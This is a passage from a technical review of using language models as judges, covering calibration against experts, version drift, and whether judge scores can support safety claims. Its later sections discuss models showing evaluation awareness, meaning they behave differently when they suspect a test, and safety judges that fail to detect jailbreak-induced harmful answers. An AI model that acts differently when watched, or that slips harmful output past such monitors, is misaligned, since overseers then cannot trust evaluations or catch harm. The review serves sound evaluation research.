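| With expert guidance | 0.73 | 84% | 0.56 |
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 79% | |

The finer rubric slightly lowered agreement with the experts, from 0.66 to 0.64. This drop is small compared with the variation among the five judges, whose correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.12, so it suggests that the 101 items alone didn't help, rather than that they did harm. Expert guidance had a larger effect and also made the judges more consistent with each other. A model may have the general criterion that a report should interpret its evidence correctly but lack information about which misinterpretations are common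 in the field.

Adding dimensions made the judges agree more with the experts but less with each other, so a team that selected instructions only by agreement between judges would have rejected an improvement.

In the last version, the judges matched the experts' preferences more often than the experts matched each other's. This doesn't make the judges better than the experts, especially if Han and colleagues compared the judges with the average of both ratings. One expert also has to write the guidance for every task, and another has to review it. That work may be worthwhile for a fixed benchmark, but not for a service that grades reports on any question a user asks.

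#### Checking the verdicts and the total separately

A benchmark that combines many small verdicts can go wrong because the judge gives wrong verdicts or because the formula combines correct verdicts badly. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested for both problems. Its benchmark measures how much knowledge about a topic a report covers, using 44,102 rubric items arranged in trees of related facts.

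Huang and colleagues compared three judges' verdicts with human-reviewed labels for 3,695 items from 12 reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 0.893 on macro-F1, a measure that gives "covered" and "not covered" equal weight. Allowing a third verdict, "partially satisfied", lowered its score to 0.806. They then chose this judge and the two-verdict scale for the benchmark. Because they used the same labels to choose and to score the judge, 0.893 is slightly optimistic. The bias is probably small with only three candidates, and choosing on six reports and testing on the other six would remove it.

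To test the formula, three experts independently rated 72 reports on breadth, depth and overall quality. The plain share of covered items had an average rank correlation of 0.60 with the experts' overall ratings. The benchmark's formula, which accounts for how the facts are connected, reached 0.83 with the same verdicts. The gain therefore came from the formula, not from better judging, and the label comparison alone would not have revealed it. The 0.83 is an average over 12 tasks with six reports each, so it is weak evidence about any single task.

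These validations also measure different things from LongJudgeBench. Checking whether a report mentions a particular relationship is much easier than deciding whether its argument is insightful, so the high agreement in DRBench Pro and the low agreement on RealDeepResearch can both be correct.

### Model-written text and self-preference

A judge that agrees with experts on human writing may agree with them less on text by language models. For each of 15 law cases, Nagl and colleagues included one solution by a person working alone, one by a person with AI help and one by a model. The judge's correlation with the blind reviewers was 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.64 on model-written ones. For the correctness of the result, the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.62.

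With only 15 model-written solutions, the 95% interval around 0.64 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the drop could be due to chance. However, all six judges also did worse in the alternative annotator test when a model had written the solutions. This may be because models write fluently even when their reasoning is wrong, so the judge sees fewer signs of a weak answer.

Nagl describes a more extreme case from Poland. A model judge received the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for a professional exam, and gave three model-written legal judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examination committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Three texts are too few to tell how common such failures are, but testing a judge only on human essays is clearly not enough to validate it for grading model-written reports.

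A judge may also favor text by its own model or by related models. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that models preferred their own output to better human work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The tasks came from Epoch's own work and its staff graded them by hand, so the finding is closer to professional research than most evidence from chat answers.

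A judge's high scores for its own reports aren't proof of self-preference, since those reports may really be better. Expert scores make it possible to separate the two:

self-preference = (judge − experts, on its own reports) − (judge − experts, on other reports)

Subtracting the second difference removes the judge's general severity. In the MT-Bench scores described earlier, GPT-5.2 scored its own answers 0.47 points above Gemini 3 Flash's, and Gemini 3 Flash scored its own 0.17 points above GPT-5.2's. The two judges' self-preferences must therefore add up to 0.64 points, but expert scores are needed to determine each judge's share. If experts scored GPT-5.2's answers 0.15 points higher, each judge's self-preference would be 0.32 points. If they scored them 0.47 points higher, GPT-5.2's self-preference would be zero and Gemini 3 Flash's would be 0.64 points.

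Nagl and colleagues argue that judges in their benchmark probably show only limited preference for models from their own provider. Their best evidence is that six judges ranked the 12 systems in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.92 against the main judge. But a judge could add a few points to the scores of its own provider's models without changing this order much, because the systems' scores differed by up to about 30 points.

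The drop in agreement with people on model-written text is weaker evidence against self-preference. They argue that favoring related models should raise agreement, but a judge that overrates only some of the model-written solutions would put them in the wrong order, which lowers the correlation.

Their data also allow a rough check for a general preference by the judge for AI-assisted writing. The judge scored solutions written with AI help about 16 points higher than unaided ones, on a 100-point scale. Blind reviewers found a gap of about 14 points on the smaller set they graded. So most of the advantage seems real, and the extra 2 points are small compared with the disagreement between reviewers.

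### Agreement without detecting quality

A judge can match expert labels for the wrong reasons. If experts usually prefer the longer of two reports, a judge that only counts words will agree with them most of the time. Researchers should compute how well simple rules match the labels before they interpret the judge's agreement.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed*, by Chen and colleagues, tests whether surface features alone can predict the preferred answer in public datasets for testing judges. Using only features such as length, punctuation and formatting, their predictor picked the preferred answer in 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in RewardBench and 67.4% in the human votes of MT-Bench. Guessing would give 50%. A judge that agreed with 70% of the MT-Bench votes would score less than 3 points higher than this predictor, which doesn't understand the text.

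Trying to remove one surface signal can introduce another. RewardBench limited the length of the preferred answers so that judges couldn't succeed by choosing the longer one. As a result, the shorter answer is the correct choice in 59.7% of pairs.

The survey set in LongJudgeBench may have a similar weakness. Each topic has four surveys, each from a different system. One system is simple and its surveys average about 2,200 tokens, while those from each of the other three average more than 23,000. If experts always ranked the short survey last, a rule that also put it last and ordered the others at random would get 75% of pairs right on average. The most accurate judge reached 82% on the structure of these surveys.

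The group also tested directly whether judges detect a change in meaning. They edited single sentences so that a scientific claim went further than its evidence, for example by deleting "may" or by extending a result from one population to a larger one. Three people confirmed the direction of each change. The verdicts of seven judges, all relatively small models, stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of edits that made a claim too strong or too broad. The judges detected 44.5% of stronger quantifiers, such as "all" instead of "some", and only 21.0% of deleted hedges.

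Larger judges may do better, and a research report gives a judge more context than a sentence does. But a judge that misses a deleted "may" could still agree with experts on most reports if careful authors also tend to write longer, better organized ones. Comparing the judge's scores for original reports and for copies with planted errors, as in the halo test, would reveal that it misses such changes.

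#### Rubrics that predict the verdict

The wording of a rubric can also predict a judge's verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on criteria from HealthBench (medical conversations) and ResearchRubrics (research questions). Without seeing any answers, the classifier predicted the judge's yes-or-no verdicts better than chance.

This may not be a fault in the judge, because few answers will satisfy a criterion that requires a specific drug and its correct starting dose, so "no" is a sensible guess before reading. Bagaria and colleagues therefore also changed the answers. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer that should satisfy the criterion and one that should violate it. The judge should have given the two answers opposite verdicts, but did so in only 37.7% of cases. When they reversed the meaning of the criterion and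 kept the answer, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and outdated model. Another small model wrote the test answers, and some may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended. The percentages therefore probably don't apply to current judges of research reports. But high agreement with experts can be misleading for any judge. If 90 out of 100 reports satisfy a criterion, a judge that always answers "yes" agrees with the experts 90% of the time. For each criterion, researchers can calculate the share of reports that received the experts' most common verdict, and count only agreement above that level as evidence that the judge has assessed the reports.

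## Calibrating the judge and checking it after model updates

Averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share, and on the Brazilian essays that error was large. Sunkavalli's 12 judges scored them 88 points below the human reference on average. Shared errors can also be more specific. In Kohli's panel, about half of the mistakes that all nine judges made were false reports of a contradiction between two sentences, although only 16.5% of the items were real contradictions. Finding and correcting such errors requires human scores.

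### Calibration on an anchor set

An anchor set is a group of texts that experts have already scored. The judge scores them too, and the comparison shows how to convert its scores to the experts' scale. The simplest conversion is a mean offset. If the judge's scores on the anchors average 450 and the experts' average 538, every later score from this judge goes up by 88 points. Linear equating converts scores with a straight line, so it can also stretch or compress them. Percentile matching (equipercentile equating) gives a text at the 80th percentile of the judge's scores the score at the 80th percentile of the experts' scores.

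Sunkavalli tested all three on the Brazilian essays, after the preregistered analyses. Each test calibrated the judges on randomly chosen anchors and measured the error on 400 other essays, and Sunkavalli repeated this 200 times. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the human scores, averaged over the 12 judges:

| Calibration | Anchor essays | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
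| Mean offset | 10 | 167 |
| Mean offset | 30 | 162 |
| Mean offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Percentile matching | 100 | 178 |

An offset estimated from ten anchor essays removes most of the error that any offset can remove. Even with a perfect offset, a judge would miss the human score by about 160 points on a typical essay. An offset estimated from ten essays is off by about 160/√10 = 51 points, and the two errors combine to √(160² + 51²) = 168, close to the 167 that Sunkavalli found. With 100 anchors, the offset is off by only 16 points, which adds almost nothing to the 160.

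The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would produce an error of about 180. Without calibration, the judges did worse than that on average. The best calibration lowered the error to 154, only 14% better than giving every essay the average score.

Percentile matching did worse than a simple offset. Sunkavalli attributes this to overfitting, but it would probably happen even with unlimited anchors. The judges' scores are less spread out than the human scores, with a standard deviation of roughly 135 points, and their correlation with the human scores averages only 0.52. Suppose an essay scores 100 points above a judge's average. The offset places it 100 points above the human average. Percentile matching places it about 130 points above, because it stretches the judge's scores, including their errors, to match the human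 spread. A least-squares line, which minimizes the squared error, places it only about 70 points above, because part of the judge's high score is probably a mistake.

In educational testing, linear equating usually means matching the average and the spread, which would give an error of about 177 points here. Sunkavalli's error of 154 points is what a least-squares line would produce. Such a line gives the most accurate score for a single essay, but it pulls scores toward the middle, so very few essays get very high or very low scores. Percentile matching keeps the distribution of human scores, so it is better for estimating how many essays deserve a top score.

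#### What calibration leaves behind

The remaining error comes mostly from disagreement about particular essays. If a judge overrates one essay by 150 points and underrates another by 150, no single offset can correct both. Noise between runs accounts for only about 2% of the remaining squared error when each score is the average of three runs.

Some of the error also comes from the correction websites' human scores. If these scores had a reliability of 0.70, even a judge that measured essay quality perfectly would appear to be off by about 99 points. Calibration also copies any leniency in the websites' scoring into the judge's scores.

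An offset applies only to the kind of text and the rubric used to estimate it. The severity of individual judges changed by up to 0.84 standard deviations of the human scores between the Brazilian and the English essays. A team that grades research reports therefore needs research reports as anchors. Du and colleagues estimate that a thorough reading takes 30 to 60 minutes, so two experts would need 100 to 200 hours in total to score 100 reports. Thirty reports would take 30 to 60 hours and, if reports behave like the essays, would be nearly as good for estimating an offset. Each dimension needs its own offset, but the experts can score all the dimensions in one reading.

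### Errors at a pass mark

Calibration matters most when scores decide who passes. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 and looked at Amazon's Nova Lite, which scores 148 points below the human reference:

| Calibration | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Mean offset | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Linear equating | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Percentile matching | 14% | 14% | 28% |

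All percentages are shares of the whole set of essays, and a verdict is wrong if it differs from the one the human score gives. Before calibration, the judge was so severe that it almost never passed an essay that should have failed. Raising all its scores passes most of the wrongly failed essays, but also some that should have failed. Percentile matching produces as many wrong passes as wrong fails, so the overall pass rate is right even though 28% of the individual verdicts are wrong.

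Moving the pass mark reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If publishing a bad report is worse than rejecting a good one, a team can require a calibrated score of 650 instead of 600. No pass mark eliminates both errors, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 judges should make pass-or-fail decisions alone, even after calibration.

Unreliable human scores explain only part of the problem. On one set of English essays, Sunkavalli used one trained rater's scores as the standard. The other trained rater wrongly failed 4% of the essays, while the uncalibrated judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86%, with a median of 66%.

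### What a model update changes

Calibration is valid only for the version of the judge that scored the anchors. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays:

| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
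| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were statistically significant. Some raised scores and others lowered them, even within the Sonnet family, so a team can't assume that newer judges are stricter. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would see its students' average fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations, even if their writing hadn't changed. Calibrating each version on 100 anchor essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

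A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of the MiniMax models on four datasets, and none of the nine tests found a significant gain in accuracy.

An update can also do damage that calibration can't repair. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had an older and a newer version of each of three open-weight judges score 348 machine learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, which an offset can largely correct. But Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Its written assessments were still specific to each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so only the final score had lost this information. Rewording the instructions restored some of the variation in scores.

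Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls on an anchor set before a new version goes into use, and a different response to each outcome:

- If the scores bunch together on a few values, keep the new judge out of use.
- If the order of the texts changes by more than it would on a rerun of the same version, score the old texts again with the new judge.
- If only the average moves, calibrate.

If a model update changes the order in which the judge ranks texts, the old texts need new scores. Two texts with the same old score can get different new ones, but a conversion formula would give both the same new score. In Zhang and Yang's data, the best single conversion removed less than 8% of the variation in how the update affected individual proposals. They chose the thresholds for their diagnostic test after seeing some of their data, although the test also gave the right diagnosis on two later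 pairs of models.

The anchors should resemble the texts that the judge will grade. Half of Zhang and Yang's 48 anchors were proposals selected or constructed to be clearly clean or clearly flawed. On the anchors, Gemma 4 looked stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations, but on ordinary proposals the difference was only 0.11 and could have been due to chance.

### Detecting a change with 20 texts

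A team can detect a change in severity by having the old and new versions score the same texts and averaging the differences. Sunkavalli simulated this check with a paired t-test, which compares the average difference with its standard error:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of texts)

The test compares each essay's scores before and after the update, so differences in quality between essays, which can be hundreds of points, don't affect it. The test's sensitivity depends on how much the score change varies from essay to essay. The standard deviation of these changes was between 47 and 104 points, depending on the pair of models.

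With 20 essays, the check detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. It usually missed the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions, because even at the lowest standard deviation, 47, the average difference between two versions has to exceed 22 points to be significant. With 100 essays, the threshold falls to about 9 points, and the check detected the Opus shift 99% of the time. Whether a team needs 100 texts depends on whether a 19-point shift would change any of its decisions.

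This check doesn't use human scores, which makes it much more practical for long reports than calibration. A team can run it on 100 reports that no expert has read, and pay for expert scores only when it has to recalibrate. The check does need the old judge's scores, which a team can't collect once that model is unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 halfway through the study. When Du and colleagues announced the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Pro, they had less than eight weeks left to compare it with possible replacements. A team can avoid this problem by having each judge score the anchors when it is first used, and keeping those scores.

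#### Repeated checks and changing texts

Providers can also change a model without announcing it, so a team may want to check continuously. But every test adds a chance of a false alarm. With 12 independent monthly checks at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated the common practice of testing the latest scores after every new observation. This raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

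Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets, at each new anchor score, that the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores has moved. It signals a change when the stake reaches 20. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, however often the team looks. Watching four dimensions for shifts in both directions takes eight separate series of bets, so the threshold rises to 160 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

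Fixed anchors also help explain a drop in a system's scores. The system may have become worse or the judge stricter, but only a change in the judge can affect scores on the anchors. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. After a switch to stricter judge instructions, it identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The texts were short, so judging each anchor again cost very little.

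However, fixed anchors can't reveal problems caused by new kinds of texts. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose its agreement with people if the texts it receives change. A judge calibrated on reports about medicine may be too lenient on reports about law. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes how a company handles this for short texts by having people label a new sample of about 300 every week, with extra weight on recent items. Labeling that many research reports would be too expensive, but experts could score a few new ones each month and add them to the anchor set.

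### Correcting an average with a small expert sample

A benchmark often needs only the average score of each system. In that case, a small expert sample can correct the average of a much larger set of judge scores. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula:

corrected average = judge's average on all texts − average of (judge − expert) on the expert sample

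Suppose a judge gives 500 reports an average of 72, and experts score 50 of them, chosen at random. On these 50, the judge's scores are 8 points higher than the experts' on average, so the corrected average is 72 − 8 = 64. The uncertainty comes from both sets of scores:

standard error = √(variance of judge scores/500 + variance of the gaps/50)

If the standard deviation is 12 for the judge's scores and 10 for the gaps, the standard error is √(144/500 + 100/50) ≈ 1.5.

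| Method | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 500 reports | 72 | 71 to 73 |
| Experts alone, 50 reports | about 64 | about 60 to 68 |
| Corrected average | 64 | 61 to 67 |

The experts' interval is based on an assumed standard deviation of 15 for their scores. The judge's interval is the narrowest, but it is centered on the wrong value. The corrected interval is as narrow as the experts' interval would be if they had scored about 100 reports instead of 50.

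How much work the judge saves depends on its correlation r with the experts. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives this formula for n expert-scored texts out of N:

effective number of expert scores = n / (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

In the example, r is about 0.75. At 0.52, the average correlation in Sunkavalli's study, 30 expert scores combined with the judge's scores would be worth only about 40 expert scores alone. Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. The expert sample should contain at least 15 texts for each system or group, and preferably 30. It must be random and separate from the texts used to tune the judge.

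Each group needs its own human-scored sample because the judge's error can differ between groups. Arawjo showed this with 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had given the essays nearly the same average score on all four topics. A panel of six judges from six providers had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human scores, which many researchers would accept as good agreement. But the panel overrated the essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06, and a standard test on its scores showed highly significant differences between topics. After a correction based on 30 human-scored essays per topic, the differences were no longer significant. When Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples, only 3.7% of them led to a false finding.

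*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers another correction which, under a mild assumption about the judge, remains accurate even if the calibration texts differ from the texts being evaluated. All of these methods correct only the average score, not the scores of individual reports.

### Learning how individual raters use the scale

Experts also differ in how they use a scale, and averaging their scores in an anchor set hides this. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) trained a small neural network to predict each rater's answers. The 24 raters each assessed about 30 conversations between users and a technical support assistant, answering nine questions about each conversation, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

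The judge, GPT-3.5, answered the same nine questions separately, and the network received the probability that the judge assigned to each possible answer. Some of the network's parameters are shared by all raters, and others are specific to each rater. If a rater almost never gives a 4, the network learns to predict fewer 4s for that rater. To score a new conversation, a team can average the predictions for the raters it trusts most.

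On 223 new conversations, the typical error in predicting overall satisfaction was:

| Method | Error on the 1–4 scale |
|---|---|
| Judge without calibration | 0.90 |
| Same average score for every conversation | 0.82 |
| Calibrated, without individual raters | 0.60 |
| Calibrated for each rater | 0.42 |

Like Sunkavalli's judges, the uncalibrated judge did worse than a constant score. Calibrating only the judge's answer about overall satisfaction reduced the error only to 0.78, so the other eight questions were needed to lower it further.

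The size of the improvement is uncertain because Hashemi and colleagues also report a correlation of only 0.35 between the calibrated predictions and the raters' scores. If that figure covered all the scores together, the error could not be much lower than 0.77. The correlation and the reported error are compatible only if the correlation was calculated another way, such as separately for each rater. In that case, most of the improvement would come from knowing which raters are generous.

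This method would be difficult to use on research reports because each expert would need 15 to 30 hours to read thirty of them carefully. With fewer scores per expert, a team can probably do little more than estimate each expert's average severity and subtract it from their scores before calibrating the judge.

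## Whether the scores can support a safety claim

Judges can help with two kinds of safety work. In a safety evaluation, a judge grades what a model produced, such as an answer to a dangerous request or a transcript (the record of everything an AI agent wrote and did during a task). In a document review, it grades what a developer wrote about a model, such as a risk report, in which the developer argues that its models are unlikely to cause severe harm.

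Developers already use judges to grade transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes an example from the system card (a published safety assessment) of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, and published the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher. One dimension was evaluation awareness, meaning that the model treats a situation as a test and lets this influence a choice. On this dimension, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's scored 6 or higher. These shares depend on how high the judge tends to score. If many transcripts score 5, a judge that gives slightly higher scores could raise the share even though the model behaved no differently.

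No developer or evaluator seems to have published a model judge's scores for a risk report on separate dimensions. The evidence on safety judges therefore comes from grading model outputs, most of them far shorter than a risk report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a written review of the risk assessment by Claude, but apparently without scores. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. Claude took 24 minutes and began by pointing out its own conflict of interest.

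### The steps from score to claim

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, proposed in 1992 to treat validation as an argument. Researchers write down every step that leads from a score to the claim they want to make, then look for evidence for each step. In the version that is now common, there are four steps. For the claim that a system is safe enough to release, they could look like this:

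| Step | What has to be true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The judge applied the rubric correctly to these transcripts | Independent expert scores, tests with planted flaws |
| Generalization | Other acceptable judges, instructions, runs and tasks would give similar scores | A G study and a D study |
| Extrapolation | The system behaves in real use as it did in the test | Comparison of the test tasks with real use, monitoring after release |
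| Decision | The score is high enough, given the harm a wrong release could do | A justified pass mark, estimates of wrong passes and wrong fails |

Strong evidence for one step can't make up for a gap in another. Evaluation awareness, for example, is mainly a problem for extrapolation. Even if a judge scores every transcript correctly, the model may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test, and adding judges wouldn't measure that difference. As cheema points out, Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction.

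Extrapolation is even harder for a risk report, because a report can argue well about a dangerous system or badly about a harmless one. A high score supports at most a claim about the quality of the argument, and even judging that quality may require information from outside the document. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude automating research and development was very low. METR's original review, which drew on non-public material from Anthropic, concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. A judge that receives only the published text can check whether the argument is complete and consistent, but not whether it agrees with such material.

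### A pass mark with a safety margin

The decision step needs a pass mark, and the mark needs a margin for measurement error. No suitable error estimates exist for risk reports or long transcripts, so Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays have to serve as a stand-in. Suppose an essay must be worth at least 600 out of 1,000 points, and a team wants no more than a 5% chance of passing an essay that is worth less. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, the required score is:

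required score = pass mark + 1.645 × standard error

The variance components gave a standard error of 98 points for one judge and one run, so the essay has to score 600 + 1.645 × 98, or about 762. The same calculation for other designs gives:

| Design | Standard error | Required score | Chance that an essay worth 700 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 1 run | 98 | 762 | 27% |
| 1 judge, 10 runs | 89 | 747 | 30% |
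| 3 judges, 1 run each | 57 | 693 | 55% |
| 10 judges, 1 run each | 31 | 651 | 94% |

All four designs protect equally well against passing a bad essay, but a single judge achieves this by rejecting most essays worth 700.

The 5% is the chance that an essay just short of the mark will pass, which differs from the share of passing essays that fall short. Suppose 90 of 100 essays are worth slightly less than 600, and the other ten are so good that they all pass. About 4.5 of the 90 pass by luck, so almost a third of the passing essays shouldn't have passed. If most systems that a company tests are unsafe, a pass is weaker evidence of safety than a reader might infer from the 95%.

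The margin also covers only errors that differ between judges. The severity that Sunkavalli's judges shared would only make the test stricter than intended, but shared leniency would be worse in a safety evaluation. If all judges overrated a certain kind of text by 50 points, the score required from three judges would have to rise from 693 to about 743. Calibration against expert scores could correct this on average, but one calibrated judge was still wrong about 26% of the essays at this mark.

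### Two statistics that can be mistaken for accuracy

Some reliability statistics apply directly to a pass mark and don't need expert scores, which makes them tempting for safety work. Zhu tested two of them on the 180 short science answers with ten-item checklists.

One is a version of the dependability coefficient for a given pass mark:

dependability index = average squared distance of true scores from the mark / average squared distance of observed scores from the mark

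This index is high when most texts score far from the cutoff, and it isn't a probability. The other statistic, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, treats the ten items as a sample from a larger set and estimates the probability that a text's result on these ten matches the result it would get on the whole set.

| Items needed to pass | Judge's actual accuracy | Dependability index: judge / error-free judge | Livingston–Lewis: judge / error-free judge |
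|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.88 / 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.81 / 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.76 / 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.77 |

Even the error-free judge stays far below 1 on both statistics, and at two of the marks the real judge gets higher values than the error-free one.

Both statistics were lower than the judge's actual accuracy here, but a team can't count on that as a safety margin. Neither calculation uses the correct verdicts, so neither can detect a judge that is consistently too lenient. Zhu simulated a judge whose stable scores differed from the correct ones, and its accuracy looked 3 to 8 percentage points higher when measured against its own stable scores than against the correct ones.

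Even a judge's actual accuracy can hide the most serious kind of error. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. If a checklist item requires a risk report to present evidence that its monitoring works, a wrong acceptance is much worse than a wrong rejection. Zhu therefore recommends publishing both error rates for each checklist item. In this test, five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few items might prevent many errors.

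Accuracy also depends on how missing verdicts are treated. With a pass mark of five items, counting the 30 answers without usable verdicts as errors lowers the accuracy from 0.93 to 0.80. Verdicts may be missing more often in safety evaluations, because a judge model can refuse to read dangerous material.

### Judges of harmful answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) provides the most pessimistic evidence. The researchers tested whether judges can tell when an attack has made a model give a harmful answer. They sent 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, using five attack methods. An automated judge selected the answers it considered harmful, and people then rated 6,642 of these from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful.

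People rated only 1,437 of the flagged answers as harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts and the distribution of ratings support the 22% figure.) Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. One judge's accuracy on answers to plain requests was 45% for one model and 58% for another.

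A different threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a judge scores a harmful answer higher than a harmless one, and random scoring would give 0.50. For one of the judges, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Combining the judges didn't help much either, because sometimes nearly all of them agreed and were still wrong.

These results don't show that current judges are useless, because the four judges tested were older, specialized safety classifiers, including one built on Llama 2, and none was a current general-purpose model. The test also left out the easy cases, since every answer had already misled or convinced another judge. If a judge grades 55% of 1,000 such answers correctly and 99% of 9,000 easier ones, its overall accuracy is almost 95%, so the near-chance results are compatible with the high agreement that earlier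 studies reported.

People didn't rate the answers that the first judge had labeled harmless, so the study can't measure how many harmful answers judges miss. For a safety claim, missing harmful answers is a more important error than flagging harmless ones. The raters also assessed whether the model had complied with the request, not whether its information was correct, so the labels measure willingness to help more than danger.

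#### Different safety criteria

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges without using human labels. The judges graded answers to about 350 questions, in English and five translations, on six criteria, such as whether an answer is safe and whether it contains enough warnings. Some questions concerned advice in regulated fields such as finance, and others concerned violence and similar harms.

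Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the financial and similar advice unsafe on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice at all. Most of the other judges rated it safe. The judges disagree about the policy, so averaging their scores would not settle this. The disagreement also fits Messing's finding that the choice of judge had a large effect on a safety benchmark's average score.

Raw agreement overstates how consistent the judges were across languages, as a comparison with Krippendorff's alpha shows. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance:

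| Judge | Same safety verdict across languages, advice | Alpha, advice | Alpha, violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-A | 98.7% | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Command-A gave the same verdict across languages in nearly all cases because it almost always gave the more common verdict. On the few answers where it gave the rarer one, it was hardly consistent across languages. GPT-4o-mini gave every piece of advice the same safety verdict, so its agreement is 100% and its alpha can't be calculated. Alpha is imprecise with so few answers in the rarer category, but Command-A's 98.7% agreement is no evidence that it recognizes unsafe advice.

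#### Different wordings of the same policy

Safety judges often receive a written policy that defines what counts as unsafe. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) rewrote such a policy, and three people confirmed that its meaning hadn't changed. Judges then applied each version to transcripts of AI agents. To separate the effect of wording from noise, the researchers took the share of verdicts that changed under a rewritten policy and subtracted the share that changed when they repeated the original.

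Moving the policy's exceptions to a section at the beginning changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts and 6.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's beyond that noise. Restructuring the sentences changed 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The policy's content did affect the verdicts. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost always from unsafe to safe.

The larger GPT-5.6-sol showed no effect of wording beyond its noise. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, mainly because 31% of its changed verdicts occurred on clear cases under rewrites that kept the meaning. However, half of the transcripts were clear cases and three of the five kinds of rewrite kept the meaning, so changes spread evenly at random would produce about 30%. The 31% figure suggests that the judge's noise isn't limited to ambiguous transcripts, but it isn't evidence that wording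 affects this judge.

For the four smaller judges, rewording the policy moved 2.9–7.4% of transcripts across a pass mark. A developer that tries several wordings and publishes the best result could gain a few percentage points without improving its system. Committing to one wording of the policy before the evaluation prevents this.

#### Dangerous capabilities

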